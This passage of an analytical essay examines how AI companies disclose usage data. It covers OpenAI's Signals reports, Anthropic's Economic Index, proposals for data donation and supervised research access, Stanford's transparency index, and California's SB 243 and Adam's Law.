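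Wide adoption of AI doesn't make access to it a right. Hundreds of millions of people play video games, but few would call access to them a basic right. Most people never need a defence lawyer, yet many countries guarantee one. To argue for a right to AI, OpenAI would have to show that people without it miss out on something they need and can't reasonably get another way. A study of ChatGPT's users leaves out people who don't have access. OpenAI's phrase "underscores our belief" is weaker than "proves", but OpenAI also sells the product.

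### From work chats to the economy

Some coverage made the first Anthropic Economic Index seem much broader than it was. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of the chats about work in the index, but Axios reported that figure as a share of all queries to Claude, with "tracks AI economy" in the headline.

The figure is evidence that coding was very common in the Claude conversations that passed Anthropic's filter. It can't show coding's share of AI's economic effects, because programmers are overrepresented among Claude's users and other workers may use different products. It also can't show whether AI is creating or destroying jobs, because the index counts conversations, not employed people.

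OpenAI (2026) makes a more ambitious version of this argument, using the way people work with AI to predict what will happen to jobs. It argues that if usage in its own Signals data suggests "augmentation rather than replacement", policy should focus more on productivity, job mobility and the quality of work.

AI can help every worker and still reduce the number of jobs. Suppose an agency's ten translators use an assistant to improve their drafts, and each now finishes twice as much. Every conversation in the logs looks like augmentation. But the agency needs only five translators if its workload stays the same, and fifteen if lower prices triple it. To tell these outcomes apart, governments need data on hiring, wages and demand, which chat logs don't contain.

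### Who controls the data

The journalist Eileen Guo reports in an article on the MIT Media Lab website that AI researchers say companies "only release the data they want us to see". Anka Reuel and Shayne Longpre of the AI Observatory say that outsiders can't check the companies' reports and that no single report is complete. Reuel worries that people are making highly consequential decisions about AI on very limited evidence.

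A company can mislead people without publishing anything false. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can update the 1.9% figure from 2025, because Signals reports only a broader category. OpenAI may have had a good reason for this, but outsiders can't tell whether the choice of categories was harmless or convenient for the company.

Missing data also makes it hard to judge safety measures. Nicholas describes how Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections soon after researchers found that leading chatbots often got such questions wrong. To judge whether the change did more good than harm, we'd need to know how many people had been asking Gemini these questions and what they did instead.

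The companies' strongest argument for withholding usage data is privacy. People tell assistants about their illnesses, marriages and employers' secrets, and removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous. Tamkin and colleagues add that reading conversations can distress reviewers, and that competitors could learn about a company's customers from usage data. They acknowledge that companies face this competitive pressure even when publication would be in the public interest. Nicholas adds that the data could embarrass a company and that rivals could use a model's replies to copy it cheaply.

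These are good reasons not to publish conversations, but they don't justify withholding definitions, error rates or the total number of users behind a percentage. Computing costs aren't much of an obstacle either. Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, so a run on a million would cost roughly $490. Staff time is probably the larger expense, since someone has to write the questions, check the results and review them for private information.

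### Ways to give outsiders more

In August 2024, Nicholas wrote that AI companies offered researchers no access to information on how people used their products. He proposed data donation, transparency reports and direct access to logs. All three now exist in some form, though direct access is limited to analyses that the company runs itself.

| Approach | What outsiders get | Main weakness | Example |
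|---|---|---|---|
| Data donation | Volunteers' full conversations | Volunteers may differ from other users | InVivoGPT |
| Transparency reports | Totals that the company publishes | The company decides what to count | OpenAI Signals |
| Supervised access | Answers to researchers' own questions | The company picks the researchers and runs the analysis | Anthropic's 2026 pilot |
| Disclosure scoring | A score for how much a company reveals | The score doesn't test whether the information is true | Stanford's transparency index |
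| Legal duties | Whatever the law specifies | A badly chosen measure is hard to change | SB 243 |

Nicholas proposed forms of data donation and transparency reporting that go further than what exists. He wanted companies to build a button for sharing chats with researchers, and lawmakers to protect researchers who collect chats with users' consent but without the company's permission. A button would make donation much easier, though people with embarrassing chats might still not use it. He also wanted transparency reports to cover high-risk areas such as health and education, with experts advising on what to measure. Companies would then be less free to report only flattering topics.

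Supervised access is the best of these options for studying rare harms, because a donated collection may contain no cases and a published total may not include the right category. Anthropic's pilot showed that a company can provide such access without handing over conversations. The check would be stronger if an independent body chose the researchers and could compare a sample of the labels with the original conversations.

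Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what companies disclose, giving one point or none for each indicator. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI gets a point for naming the program that collects web pages for training and explaining how sites can opt out. The "usage data" indicator covers user data that goes into training, rather than what people use the model for. OpenAI gets no point for it because it doesn't name the main sources of that data.

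Scores like these can push companies to reveal more, but a high score doesn't mean that the information is accurate or reassuring. For example, a company can earn the point for data workers' pay and conditions by disclosing that it doesn't know what they are. If someone scored usage reports the same way, a company could get full marks for publishing very high error rates, though readers would at least know how far to trust the figures.

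### What the law requires

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes a small reporting duty. From July 2027, companies that run companion chatbots must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe how they respond to suicidal thoughts. An earlier version of the bill also required outside audits, but legislators replaced these with self-reporting. Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support partly for that reason, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

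The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because the law doesn't require companies to report how many users or conversations they had. If one company reports 50,000 referrals and another reports 5,000, the first may have ten times as many users, or it may show a crisis line whenever someone mentions feeling sad. The second may have fewer people in distress, or it may fail to notice them. One person can also receive several referrals. If companies reported their total users and the number of different people they referred, the state could at least calculate a rate. Clinicians could also check how many people the systems missed.

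Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Companies that let children use companion chatbots must assess the risks before release, publish a child safety policy and undergo independent audits (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Most of these duties begin in July 2027. The audits restore some of the outside scrutiny that SB 243 lost.

Adam's Law requires companies to either determine each user's age or apply its protections for children to everyone. Companies that determine ages will be able to see how many minors use their chatbots and what they use them for. OpenAI's Signals can't show this because it excludes users who say they are under 18.
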